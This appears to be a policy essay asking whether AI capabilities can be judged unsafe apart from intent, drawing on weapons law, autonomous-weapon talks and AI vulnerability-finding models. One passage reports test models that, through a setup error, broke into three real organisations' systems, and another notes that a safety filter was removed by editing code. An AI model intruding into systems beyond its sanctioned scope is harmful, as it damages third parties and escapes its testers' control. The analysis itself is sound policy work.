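# Whether some AI capabilities can be judged unsafe independently of deployer intent

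## What it means to judge a capability apart from intent

The law mostly judges tools by how people use them. Owning a kitchen knife is legal, stabbing someone with it is a crime, and the court that tries the crime will ask what the attacker meant to do. A few things, such as nuclear weapons, are illegal for any private person to own, whatever they plan to do with them. The question is whether any capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system deserves similar treatment, so that a government or the system's developer could call it unsafe and forbid it no matter who deploys the system or why. This is hard to answer because most AI models, the trained programs at the core of these systems, are dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful uses, and often the same capability serves both.

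### Terms, and whose intent counts

A capability is something a system can do when it tries, or when someone tries to make it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give nearly the same definition in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, where a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at the task when trying. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, use the word for performance under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and enough resources, which can be far better than performance in ordinary use.

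A propensity is what a system tends to do unasked. A model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon but declines to has the capability without the propensity. General skill also predicts safety poorly. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests for unsafe tendencies in biology, chemistry, cyberattack and self-proliferation, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their scores on a popular ranking of general ability. This correlation doesn't show how a specific dangerous skill relates to the tendency to use it. More capability never lowers the chance of success at a task, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak, so *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models success as most likely when a propensity lies inside an "ideal band". A regulator can therefore set a single upper limit for a capability more easily than for a propensity. Tests of propensity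 also lag behind tests of capability. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of one coding model, contains only one propensity test, which is for honesty.

Use is what people do with a system in a particular setting. A safeguard limits what a model will do or who can reach it, but leaves the underlying ability in place. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for malicious code and an identity check on customers. By contrast, removing violent pictures from an image generator's training data prevents the model from gaining the full ability. The difference matters when someone removes a safeguard. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) note in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code.

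The developer builds the model, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it tasks. These roles can belong to one company or to unrelated parties, and the intent behind each can differ. For example, a developer might train a model for programmers in general, a hospital might deploy it to check its own software, and an employee might ask it for a way into a colleague's account. A rule may depend on what the developer built the system to do, what service the deployer means to offer, or what the user wants from a given request.

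Judging a capability apart from the deployer's intent still involves assumptions about intent. Suppose a regulator bans a model because some of its users will commit crimes with it. The regulator ignores the deployer's good faith and does not examine the plans of the particular person who wants the model, but the ban still rests on the intents one should expect across the whole population of users.

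### Three things "unsafe whatever the intent" can mean

Judging a capability unsafe apart from intent can mean that nobody could use it lawfully. Very few AI capabilities meet this standard. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generally oppose judging models apart from their setting, but they allow an exception for sexual images of children, which are wrong regardless of what anyone does with them. Their first example was sexual images made without the subject's consent, but they withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. The correction shows how narrow the category is, because if consent would make an image lawful, the ability to make such images has a lawful use.

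A weaker claim is that a capability can have lawful uses and still be unsafe whoever deploys it, because the expected harm outweighs the benefit of those uses. Anderljung and Hazell write that society should prefer some capabilities not to exist, and cite DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from pictures of people. An adult could use it on her own photograph, so the objection to it must be that the harm from abuse far outweighs the benefit of such uses.

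The remaining claim is that a system can cause harm that no person intended. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, separates unacceptable uses by people from unacceptable behaviours by systems, and bans those behaviours whether or not they serve a human request. Under this rule, an AI agent must not spy through webcams even if spying would help it finish a legitimate errand. Anderljung and Hazell limit "misuse" to intentional use and exclude accidents and incompetence, so policies that target misuse in this sense do not cover such harm. But capability alone does not produce the harm here. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) holds that estimating how likely a capability is to cause harm also requires assessing the system's propensity to use it. Stix and colleagues add the setting, the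 resources the system can reach, and its permissions.

### One model, three deployers

One example is a model that finds vulnerabilities in software, which are mistakes that let an outsider do something the program's owner never allowed. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch repairs it. Attackers writing exploits and developers writing patches both have to find the vulnerability first.

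In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to a model named Claude Mythos Preview so that they could defend their own software by searching it for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. In a separate scan of open-source software, reviewers (mostly outside security firms) examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated as serious; 90.6 per cent were real flaws and 62.4 per cent were both real and serious. By Anthropic's count, 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to the software's maintainers had been patched, which left most of them open to anyone else who found them. The company cited the 90 days that maintainers customarily get, unannounced patches and overworked maintainers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026)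 called the company's refusal to release details a big problem and rejected the idea that Mythos is better than other models at this work.

Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reports what Google believes may be the first known case of criminals using AI to find and weaponise a previously unknown flaw. The flaw made it possible to bypass the second login step on a widely used open-source system, but the attempt failed. Google's evidence that AI was involved is circumstantial. The code had over-explained comments and an invented severity rating, both common in machine-written programs.

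Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives an example of careless testing causing harm. The company and a testing partner had models try to break into fictional targets and told them they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding, the models did have access, and they got into the systems of three real organisations. Nobody wanted this, and Anthropic found no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. The incidents are good evidence that harm can happen without anyone intending it, but poor evidence about whether expert flaw-finding is especially dangerous, because the models got in by basic means such as weak passwords.

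Defenders use such a model lawfully, so the claim that nobody could is false. Even the wording of a request may not distinguish a defender from a criminal. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US order of June 2026 against that later model was based on a request to read some code and fix its flaws.

Whether the expected harm outweighs the benefit depends on how quickly vulnerabilities are patched relative to how quickly they are exploited, and on who has the model. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of models like Mythos Preview, and that it was withholding them from the public for that reason. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. Anthropic was thus treating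 the same capability as acceptable for about 200 chosen organisations but not for the general public. That position can't be expressed as a judgment of the capability alone, because it depends on who has access.

The claim about unintended harm is sound, because the tester's good faith protected nobody. But the natural remedy for such harm is containment, with a sealed test environment and someone watching the logs. The claim supports a ban only where containment isn't possible.

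### The argument for prohibition

The case for forbidding a capability with no inquiry into intent has three premises.

1. Testers can identify the capability before anyone uses it.
2. No feasible safeguard, and no limit on who the users are, brings its harm down to an acceptable level.
3. Its benefits do not justify the harm that remains, or people can get those benefits more safely.

Therefore a government may prohibit the capability without asking what the developer, the deployer or the user intends.

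Premise 1 is stronger when a test reveals a capability than when it doesn't. A model that finds a real flaw during a test has shown that it can find flaws, but a failure is weak evidence that it can't, because better prompting might have succeeded. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that current tests cannot generally rule out a harmful capability. The premise also assumes that people know what to look for. For loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities are necessary, what smaller abilities make them up, or at what level they become dangerous.

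Premises 2 and 3 depend on each other, as a calculation proposed by Anderljung and Hazell shows. They propose to judge any restriction by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from proper use. The targetedness ratio is the share of the harm that the restriction removes divided by the share of the benefit that it destroys. (One sentence of their paper inverts this second ratio, but their formula and later discussion define it as here.) If the product exceeds 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it destroys benefit. A total ban removes all the harm and all the benefit, so its targetedness ratio is exactly 1, and it passes the test only if misuse does more harm than proper use does good.

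An excess of harm over benefit does not justify a ban until the alternatives have failed, which is why the argument needs premise 2. In an invented example, misuse of a model does 150 units of harm a year and proper use does 100 units of good. With no rule, society is 50 units worse off, and a ban brings the balance to zero. A filter that stops 60 per cent of the harm and loses 3 per cent of the good leaves 97 units of good and 60 of harm, a net gain of 37, so it is better than the ban. If the filter stops only 20 per cent of the harm, 120 units of harm remain against 97 of good, and the ban is better. Real figures are hard to find, especially for harms that are rare and enormous.

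Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restrictions on capabilities are warranted when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. Their "restrictions" include filters and limits on access as well as bans, and they call such tools blunt because the tools operate far from the eventual harm. Their reasoning therefore supports filters and access limits more readily than bans.

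Narayanan and Kapoor object to judging capabilities this way. They argue that safety depends on the setting, so with few exceptions one cannot ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how it will run. Their best example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link. The email itself is ordinary text, and the harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model never sees. A developer could therefore prevent a model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all. Traditional safety engineering also ties safety to the setting, according to McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, weather and speeds, while work on the most advanced AI models typically looks at dangers apart from any specific application. *AI safety is sometimes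 a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, takes the moderate position that some protective measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of deployment.

The objection refutes the view that a model can be dangerous apart from any setting, but the numbered argument requires only that the harm stay unacceptable in every setting where people could realistically place the model. That claim about settings can be true or false. Part of the objection also supports premise 2. If a model cannot tell a defender's request from a criminal's, a safeguard that relies on the model's judgement of a single request cannot either. That leaves control over users, defences elsewhere, or prohibition. Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences elsewhere, such as email scanners. In 2024 they also rated the added risk from openly released models that detect software flaws as low,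 but Anthropic's 2026 decision to hold back Mythos Preview suggests that this estimate is outdated.

### Why timing matters

Testers can measure a capability before release, but courts can punish a use only after it happens. The World Economic Forum piece makes the same distinction between rules on human use, which mostly work through penalties after a violation, and rules on system behaviour, which can also work through design requirements and licences beforehand. Punishment suits harms that a society can survive and offenders it can catch. It comes too late after a mass killing, and never comes if the offender is in a country that will not extradite him. The developer also can't examine users' intent at the moment of release, because there are no users yet. And if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, anyone with a copy can probably remove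 the safeguards. For these reasons, AI developers' own safety frameworks rely on early measurement. They set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt.

Judging a capability early also has weaknesses. Developers often discover unexpected capabilities only after deployment. Testing can do damage, as the careless tester's case shows; Anthropic had left the usual safeguards off because it wanted to measure what the underlying models could do. A verdict can also go out of date quickly. Three weeks after writing that nobody's safeguards were good enough for models like Mythos Preview, Anthropic had Fable 5 on general release. It said the new model's safeguards "greatly reduce" misuse for cybersecurity tasks, though it expected that someone would eventually find a way to bypass them broadly. Premise 2 describes the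 safeguards of a given month, so a prohibition based on it needs a review date.

Existing law contains three tests that come close to judging a thing in advance. The no-lawful-use test, from weapons law, prohibits a thing if nobody could use it lawfully in its normal circumstances of use. A purpose test prohibits or allows a thing based on why its maker designed it or why its holder keeps it, so it still depends on intent. A risk-benefit test restricts a thing if its expected harm, after feasible precautions, outweighs its benefit.

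## Weapons that cannot be used lawfully

The no-lawful-use test is part of international humanitarian law, the rules that limit how people fight wars. Limits on weapons are among the oldest of these rules, and Greenwood, in *The Law of Weaponry*, traces bans on poisoned weapons back many centuries. The main modern text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, counted 174 parties to the protocol, which the United States signed but never ratified. Customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states, binds even countries that have not joined the relevant treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, has set out the customary rules in a study that numbers each one.

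Specific treaties cover chemical weapons and a few others. Most weapons have no such treaty, and Jevglevskaja points out that only general and rather abstract rules govern them. Two of those rules prohibit weapons because of their inherent characteristics.

### Superfluous injury and indiscriminate effects

Article 35(2) of the Protocol forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Rule 70 of the ICRC study is the customary-law version, and *General Principles on the Use of Weapons* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) finds that it applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states. The rule mostly protects soldiers because, as the ICRC's *Unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury* explains, the law already forbids causing suffering to civilians.

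States first banned a weapon on this ground in 1868, when a conference in St Petersburg outlawed small exploding bullets. Carnahan explains in *Weapons* that an ordinary bullet already put a soldier out of action, so the explosion usually made a disabling wound worse and gained nothing. He adds that terrible injuries alone do not make a weapon unlawful, because one must weigh the suffering against the military advantage. In the First World War, British airmen fired incendiary bullets at enemy aircraft, and Germany threatened to try captured airmen as war criminals but backed down. Lawyers today generally accept such bullets in air warfare and reject them in infantry rifles, presumably because setting fire to an aircraft brings a military advantage that setting fire to a soldier does not. Applying the rule therefore means comparing harm with benefit, as in a risk-benefit test, although only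 military benefit counts.

The other rule concerns weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Article 51(4)(b) forbids attacks with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and Article 51(4)(c) forbids attacks with a weapon whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. Rule 71 of the ICRC study states a customary ban on the weapons themselves. The scope of Rule 71 is slightly unclear. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* bases it on the inability to aim, and concedes that the language about limiting effects "begs the question" of what the limits are. The ICRC's advice to weapons reviewers covers both weapons that cannot be aimed and weapons whose effects cannot be limited. According to the ICRC (2014), the required limits are notably those on disproportionate attacks, in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military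 advantage, so a rule that looks absolute involves a second weighing exercise.

Neither rule depends on what the attacker wants. A commander who fires an unaimable rocket at a town breaks the rule against weapons that cannot be aimed, even if the commander sincerely hopes it lands on the barracks. Article 51(4)(a) separately covers attacks that the attacker did not direct at a military target, where the attacker's conduct matters, whatever the weapon.

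### How a weapons review works

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party to determine in advance whether using a new weapon would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that party. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) explains how to do this, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes much the same steps.

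Reviewers first decide whether the article applies. It covers weapons, other "means" of warfare, and "methods". Buchan takes a weapon to be an instrument for making attacks, a means to be equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, and a method to be the way troops use either, such as high-altitude bombing. The ICRC's guide also includes goods bought off the shelf and old weapons modified in a way that changes their function. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and may not rely on the opinion of the seller or another government.

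The reviewers next check whether a treaty the state has joined, or a customary rule, bans or restricts this kind of weapon by name. If not, they apply the general rules: the two described above, the limits on damage to the natural environment, and the ban on disproportionate attacks. Where no treaty or customary rule covers the weapon, the ICRC wants a last check against "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", phrases from the Martens clause of 1899. Buchan thinks states have not accepted the clause as a separate ground for banning weapons, and would use it only to interpret other rules. The dispute matters most for new technology, since this check is the only step at which a weapon could fail because people find it abhorrent.

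Reviewers need evidence of how accurate the weapon is, how often it fails, how large an area it affects, and whether anyone can control its effects in time and space. They also look at the likely size of the wounds and the share of victims who die. Finally, they need to know how troops will use the weapon, because its effects depend on both its design and how it is used.

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, quoted in the guide, says states should assess a weapon's "normal or expected use". They need not foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon. The commentary distinguishes unlawful weapons from unlawful acts on the same basis. Poison is unlawful in itself, and so is a weapon so imprecise that it would inevitably cause indiscriminate damage. A precise weapon remains lawful even if soldiers unlawfully use it against civilians.

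The phrase "in some or all circumstances" lets reviewers do more than approve or reject a weapon. If every normal use would be unlawful, development or purchase has to stop. If only some uses would be, the reviewers can ask for design changes before approving the weapon, or approve it with conditions that go into the rules troops follow in combat. Buchan, for example, would allow incendiary weapons against structures and vehicles with nobody in or near them, but not against people. The ICRC suggests similar conditions for a weapon with a very wide blast, which soldiers could seldom use lawfully among civilians. If the reviewers find no problem, they approve the weapon without conditions. Approval can lapse, because a later modification, a new treaty or new evidence about performance calls for another review.

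The assumption of normal use fits armies better than it fits companies that sell AI models. An army writes the instructions for its own weapons, trains the people who fire them and can punish those who disobey, so it largely determines the expected use. A company that offers a model to the public has much less control and should expect some people to use it for crime. A reviewer who ignored misuse would easily pass a model that finds software flaws, since repairing software is a normal use, even though misuse was the main reason for worrying about that model. Anyone who applies the Article 36 method to AI would therefore have to count predictable misuse as expected use, which would make the review much more like a risk-benefit test.

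There is also little practice to learn from. Jevglevskaja found at least 20 states with a review process, while Buchan cites fewer than 20, and either number is a small fraction of the parties. The reviewers work for the government that wants the weapon, usually in secret. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, but denies that Article 36 reflects customary law.

### Three hard cases

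The V-2, a ballistic missile that Germany fired at cities in the Second World War, is the standard example of a weapon that nobody could aim. Carnahan writes that its crews could not direct it at any target smaller than a city. But it was far from the deadliest weapon used against Britain. Parks (1990), in *Air War and the Law of War*, reproduces a count of 60,595 civilians killed there: 51,509 by bombing, 6,184 by flying bombs, 2,754 by rockets and 148 by guns firing across the Channel. Bombs killed almost nineteen times as many people as rockets, yet lawyers do not class the aerial bomb as indiscriminate by nature, because a crew can aim one, if only roughly. The category depends on how well people can control a weapon and is a poor guide to how much damage the weapon does. A test for AI modelled on this category might catch an erratic system of modest power and miss a reliable one that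 could help kill thousands.

A weapon's accuracy can also change during its life. In *Indiscriminate Attack*, Gutman and Kuttab describe how Iraq tripled the range of its Scud missiles to 560 miles, which made an already imprecise weapon less accurate. When Iraq fired them at Israel in 1991, the margin of error was at least 2,000 yards. Carnahan reports that the US Department of Defense told Congress that the missiles were indiscriminate and that using them was a war crime. Under the ICRC's guidance, the longer range would have called for a new review, whatever a review of the original missile had found.

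Unlike the V-2, a contagious biological agent might be delivered precisely to an enemy camp, so it could pass Article 51(4)(b), but it fails Article 51(4)(c) because infected people travel. The ICRC says of biological weapons in general that their effects escape the launcher's control and necessarily create a risk of excessive civilian deaths. Agents that spread from person to person are the clearest case of a weapon that is unlawful by nature, since better training or a more careful commander would not stop the spread. An agent that harms only those who inhale it behaves more like a gas, and a lawyer would have to argue about wind and distance to show that it fails Article 51(4)(c). States avoided that argument by banning biological weapons in a separate treaty, which uses a purpose test.

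In the third case, forces of the breakaway Serb territory of Krajina fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb in May 1995, during the war in Croatia, and killed seven people. Each rocket's cluster warhead scattered 288 bomblets. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried the territory's president, Milan Martić. According to ICRC records, when the tribunal's judges reviewed the indictment in 1996, they examined the attack under customary law, including the ban on weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. No rule at the time banned cluster weapons as such.

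In its 2007 judgment, the trial chamber noted that the Orkan rocket was unguided and that the crews had fired it from close to its maximum range of 50 kilometres. At that distance it could miss by about a kilometre in any direction. The judges concluded that the rocket's characteristics, together with the range "in this specific instance", made it incapable of hitting specific targets. They called it an indiscriminate weapon and treated the presence of military targets in Zagreb as irrelevant. They still considered what the people responsible had known about the rocket's effects, because a criminal conviction requires a guilty state of mind even when the ban on the weapon doesn't depend on one.

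The judges in the Martić case called the rocket an indiscriminate weapon, but they relied on the range and the city's dense population, neither of which is a property of the rocket. A crew firing the same rocket from much closer, at tanks in open country, might have complied with the law. Carnahan makes the same point about air-dropped cluster bombs, which he does not consider strictly indiscriminate because pilots can direct them at airfields, rail yards and tank formations. The result in Martić was still right. The ICRC reads Article 51(4)(b) as covering both weapons that strike blindly and weapons that are too inaccurate in the circumstances of their use. The ICRC (2020) has similar concerns about firing unguided rockets into populated areas generally. On the ICRC's reading of Article 51(4)(b), the tribunal judged the weapon in its setting, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor think people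 should judge AI models.

### Why the World Court left nuclear weapons undecided

Nuclear weapons seem the most likely to be completely prohibited by the general rules. In 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main judicial body, whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court's answer, contains the best-known statement of the rule on indiscriminate weapons. The Court reasoned that states must never make civilians the object of attack, and so must never use weapons "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". It called this principle "intransgressible", meaning that no state may depart from it. It also defined unnecessary suffering as harm greater than a state needs to cause to achieve a legitimate military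 objective.

The Court then found no treaty or customary rule that completely banned nuclear weapons as such. It applied the general rules instead and concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph containing these conclusions, and the president's casting vote carried it. Three of the seven who voted against it did so because they thought nuclear weapons were unlawful without exception.

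The Court was undecided partly because it lacked facts. Some states had argued that a small, "clean" nuclear weapon could destroy a military target and spare civilians. The Court noted that none of them had explained exactly when this would be possible, or shown that a limited use would not escalate. It found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law, but said it did not have enough to conclude with certainty that every use would be unlawful.

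The other reason was as much political as legal. Every state has a right to survive and to defend itself, and the Court would not ignore the policy of nuclear deterrence, which many governments had followed for decades. This is hard to reconcile with the word "intransgressible", because if no state may ever use a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, that includes a state facing defeat. The lack of facts is the more defensible reason, and the more relevant one here, because a claim that something has no lawful use covers every use, and one credible exception would disprove it.

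### The empty desert

Britain offered the Court such an exception when it said that a low-yield nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas, or against troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians. The same argument would cover a V-2 fired at an armoured division alone in the Sahara, which would hit only soldiers or empty desert. If one imaginable lawful use is enough to exempt a weapon, then almost no weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and the no-lawful-use test bans almost none.

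The most direct reply is that a weapon should be judged by its normal use. Germany did not build the V-2 for desert battles, and a reviewer in 1944 would have had to consider the attacks on London and Antwerp. If an unlikely misuse does not make a weapon unlawful, an unlikely lawful use should not make it lawful. The 1987 commentary states only the first of these points, but it judges weapons by their normal or expected use, and that standard should apply to both.

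A government could get around this reply by adopting the rocket for desert warfare only and writing that restriction into its orders. The reviewers would then have to approve the rocket on that condition, since it would be unlawful in only some circumstances. So the objection succeeds against many outright bans and replaces them with conditions. Whether this is good enough depends on whether the army will keep to the condition when it is losing and the only target in range is a city.

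Some weapons are unlawful even in a desert with no civilians. A contagious disease released there can reach civilians when an infected soldier goes home. The rule against superfluous injury protects soldiers themselves, so poisoning an enemy patrol is unlawful however far away civilians are. The objection that a weapon could be used lawfully in an empty desert is therefore strongest for weapons that are merely inaccurate, and weak for those that spread or that injure people in a forbidden way.

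The AI equivalent of the desert example is a sealed laboratory. Researchers can run a model with dangerous skills on a computer that has no network connection and learn something useful without harming anybody. This refutes the claim that nobody could lawfully use the model, but not the case for banning its release, because most users would not run it in a sealed laboratory. Like the desert example, this one is weaker if the danger can escape. Anthropic's testers, for instance, wrongly believed that their models had no internet access.

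### Treaties that go further than the test

Since the general rules prohibit so few weapons on their own, states have banned some by treaty. The ICRC (2017) lists anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons among those completely prohibited, whereas incendiary weapons are only restricted in certain situations. Governments banned several of the prohibited weapons even though lawyers could describe a lawful use for them.

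Blinding lasers are the best example of a weapon banned before any army had used it widely. In 1988 a US Army legal memorandum concluded that using lasers against soldiers would not cause unnecessary suffering, compared with other lawful ways of wounding them. The argument is uncomfortable but has some force, since the law lets a soldier shoot an enemy dead. States adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons on 13 October 1995, and by July 2024 it had 110 parties, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law.

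The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, as their only combat function or as one of several. Armies also use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some of these can blind a person who looks into them. Those lasers remain legal, but states must take precautions when using them. A ban on every laser capable of blinding would have taken away equipment that the states wanted to keep, so they banned a design purpose instead. This is a discouraging precedent for AI in one respect, because developers rarely design general-purpose models for the harm that people fear.

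The main problem with anti-personnel mines is that they remain dangerous long after they are laid. A mine explodes when someone steps on it, whether that person is a soldier or a farmer who returns ten years later. Customary law, as the ICRC summarises it, still permits landmines, but it requires armies to take particular care when laying them and, when the fighting ends, to remove them, make them harmless or help others do so. An army that fenced, mapped and cleared its minefields could comply. The mine-ban treaty of 18 September 1997 prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, however careful an army is. A party may not even store them for a use that customary law would permit. The treaty has a small exception for mines kept to train people in finding and clearing them.

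Cluster munitions raise a similar problem. Carnahan describes an American cluster bomb that carries 202 bomblets. If 95 per cent explode as intended, about ten remain on the ground. These can endanger civilians for decades, even when a careful crew dropped the bomb on a proper military target. The total harm can become unacceptable even if no single attack is unlawful, and reviewers who consider one normal use at a time can easily overlook it. States responded in 2008 with a convention that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions.

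That convention also shows how to ban a class of weapon by its technical features. It exempts a munition if it contains fewer than ten bomblets and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and to deactivate itself. An inspector can check these features without asking what the owner intends. The features are proxies for the negotiators' concerns about wide-area effects and unexploded bomblets, and a manufacturer who solves those problems may keep the product.

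Treaties bind only the states that join and remain in them. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither the mine ban nor the cluster-munition ban. In 2025, during Russia's war in Ukraine, Lithuania left the cluster-munition convention, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban.

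## Autonomous weapons: which to ban and which to regulate

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon picks out and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. Proposals from the ICRC and from a group of government experts in Geneva both take a two-tier approach. The first tier bans systems that cannot comply with the law of war. The second allows the rest but limits their targets, duration and area of operation, and requires human supervision. The ban applies regardless of who holds the weapon, while the second tier mostly regulates what commanders do. Much of the disagreement is about how many weapons belong in the first tier.

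### What the ICRC would ban

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* describes autonomous weapons as systems that attack when a sensor detects heat, shape, movement or a radar signal that matches a stored target profile, such as the outline of a type of tank. The person who activated the system therefore doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. This doesn't require AI. Landmines work this way, and so do some of the guns that defend warships against missiles. A drone that flies itself to a target a person chose does not count, because only its navigation is autonomous.

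The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it defines as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It argues that someone who cannot tell what a weapon will do cannot direct it at a military target. The ICRC is most worried about machine-learning systems whose inner workings are opaque, especially those that keep changing after an attack has begun. It also doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of complex swarms, in which interactions between the machines can produce behaviour that nobody programmed.

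The ICRC would also prohibit any autonomous weapon designed or used to target people directly. Whether the law protects a person depends on context and can change within seconds. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy loses his protection from attack while he is taking part in the fighting, but one who steals them to sell keeps it. Soldiers have no single agreed way to signal surrender, and some states read a white flag as an offer to talk. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it. The person who activates the weapon cannot know whether the soldier it finds hours later will be fighting, unconscious or surrendering. The ICRC adds that using such weapons in swarms could break the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

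This second ban goes further than a no-lawful-use test because it rests on a claim about likelihood. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It openly wants states to ban such weapons before they spread, as they did with blinding lasers. The argument is stronger in one respect than the case against merely inaccurate weapons, because those can be used lawfully in a desert with no civilians, while an autonomous weapon could still unlawfully attack soldiers there who are wounded or surrendering.

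For all other autonomous weapons the ICRC proposes limits:

- They may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships. A truck that the enemy has borrowed to carry troops is a military target only while it does so, and a similar truck may be full of fleeing civilians.
- They may operate only for a limited time, over a limited area and on a limited scale, in places where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
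- People must supervise them effectively and be able to step in and switch them off, and where necessary the weapons must destroy or disable themselves.

The proposed bans would restrict little of what most armies do today. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, mostly where civilians are absent, and human operators watch almost all of these weapons in real time. However, the ICRC also reports that armies are widening the range of targets.

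### The wording of the Geneva draft

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also contains the protocol on blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Its draft of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), prohibits using these systems "in all circumstances" if they are "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", "inherently indiscriminate", or "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law). A separate paragraph prohibits using them if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use".

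The first of these paragraphs adds little. Two of its grounds repeat rules that already bind every weapon, and the third is a no-lawful-use test, so a government could exempt almost any system by describing one lawful use for it. The separate paragraph on circumstances would do more. It could forbid using a drone over a port even if the same drone is acceptable over empty sea, and nobody would have to show that the drone is unlawful everywhere. The draft would also prohibit states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot comply with the law, except for a minimum number kept for training and developing countermeasures.

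The draft's second tier requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and ensure that a person can switch the system off in time or that it can disable itself. They should also prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention. One measure, restricting the systems to military objects, comes close to the ICRC's ban on targeting people. But the draft only states that states "should" do this, and it has no outright ban on autonomous attacks against people.

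The group agreed on a weaker final version in early September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law of war and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement. However, the group removed references to design and development and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, at the insistence of Russia, the United States and others. These cuts matter for judging a weapon in advance, because engineers can act on a rule about design years before a war, whereas a rule about use first applies when a commander is deciding whether to launch. According to a UN transcript, Turkey put on record its understanding that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standards.

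### A ship's missile defence and a drone over a city

Two examples help to compare the main positions. One is a warship gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself, while a sailor watches and can stop it. The other is a hypothetical loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It flies over a city and attacks anyone whose outline and movements match its profile of an enemy fighter.

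Some opponents of these weapons hold that full autonomy is inherently unlawful. Their best argument starts from a premise the ICRC shares, that the legal rules on attack bind human beings, who must judge whether each attack is lawful. If nobody chose this particular target, they say, nobody made that judgement. The argument gives the right answer for the drone but works badly for the ship's gun, because the captain can judge beforehand that anything approaching the ship at that speed and on that course is a missile, and that shooting it down is lawful. Opponents can reply that a gun with a sailor watching is not fully autonomous. That would exempt the gun, but the position then depends on how much supervision is enough, and a sailor with only a few seconds to object provides little.

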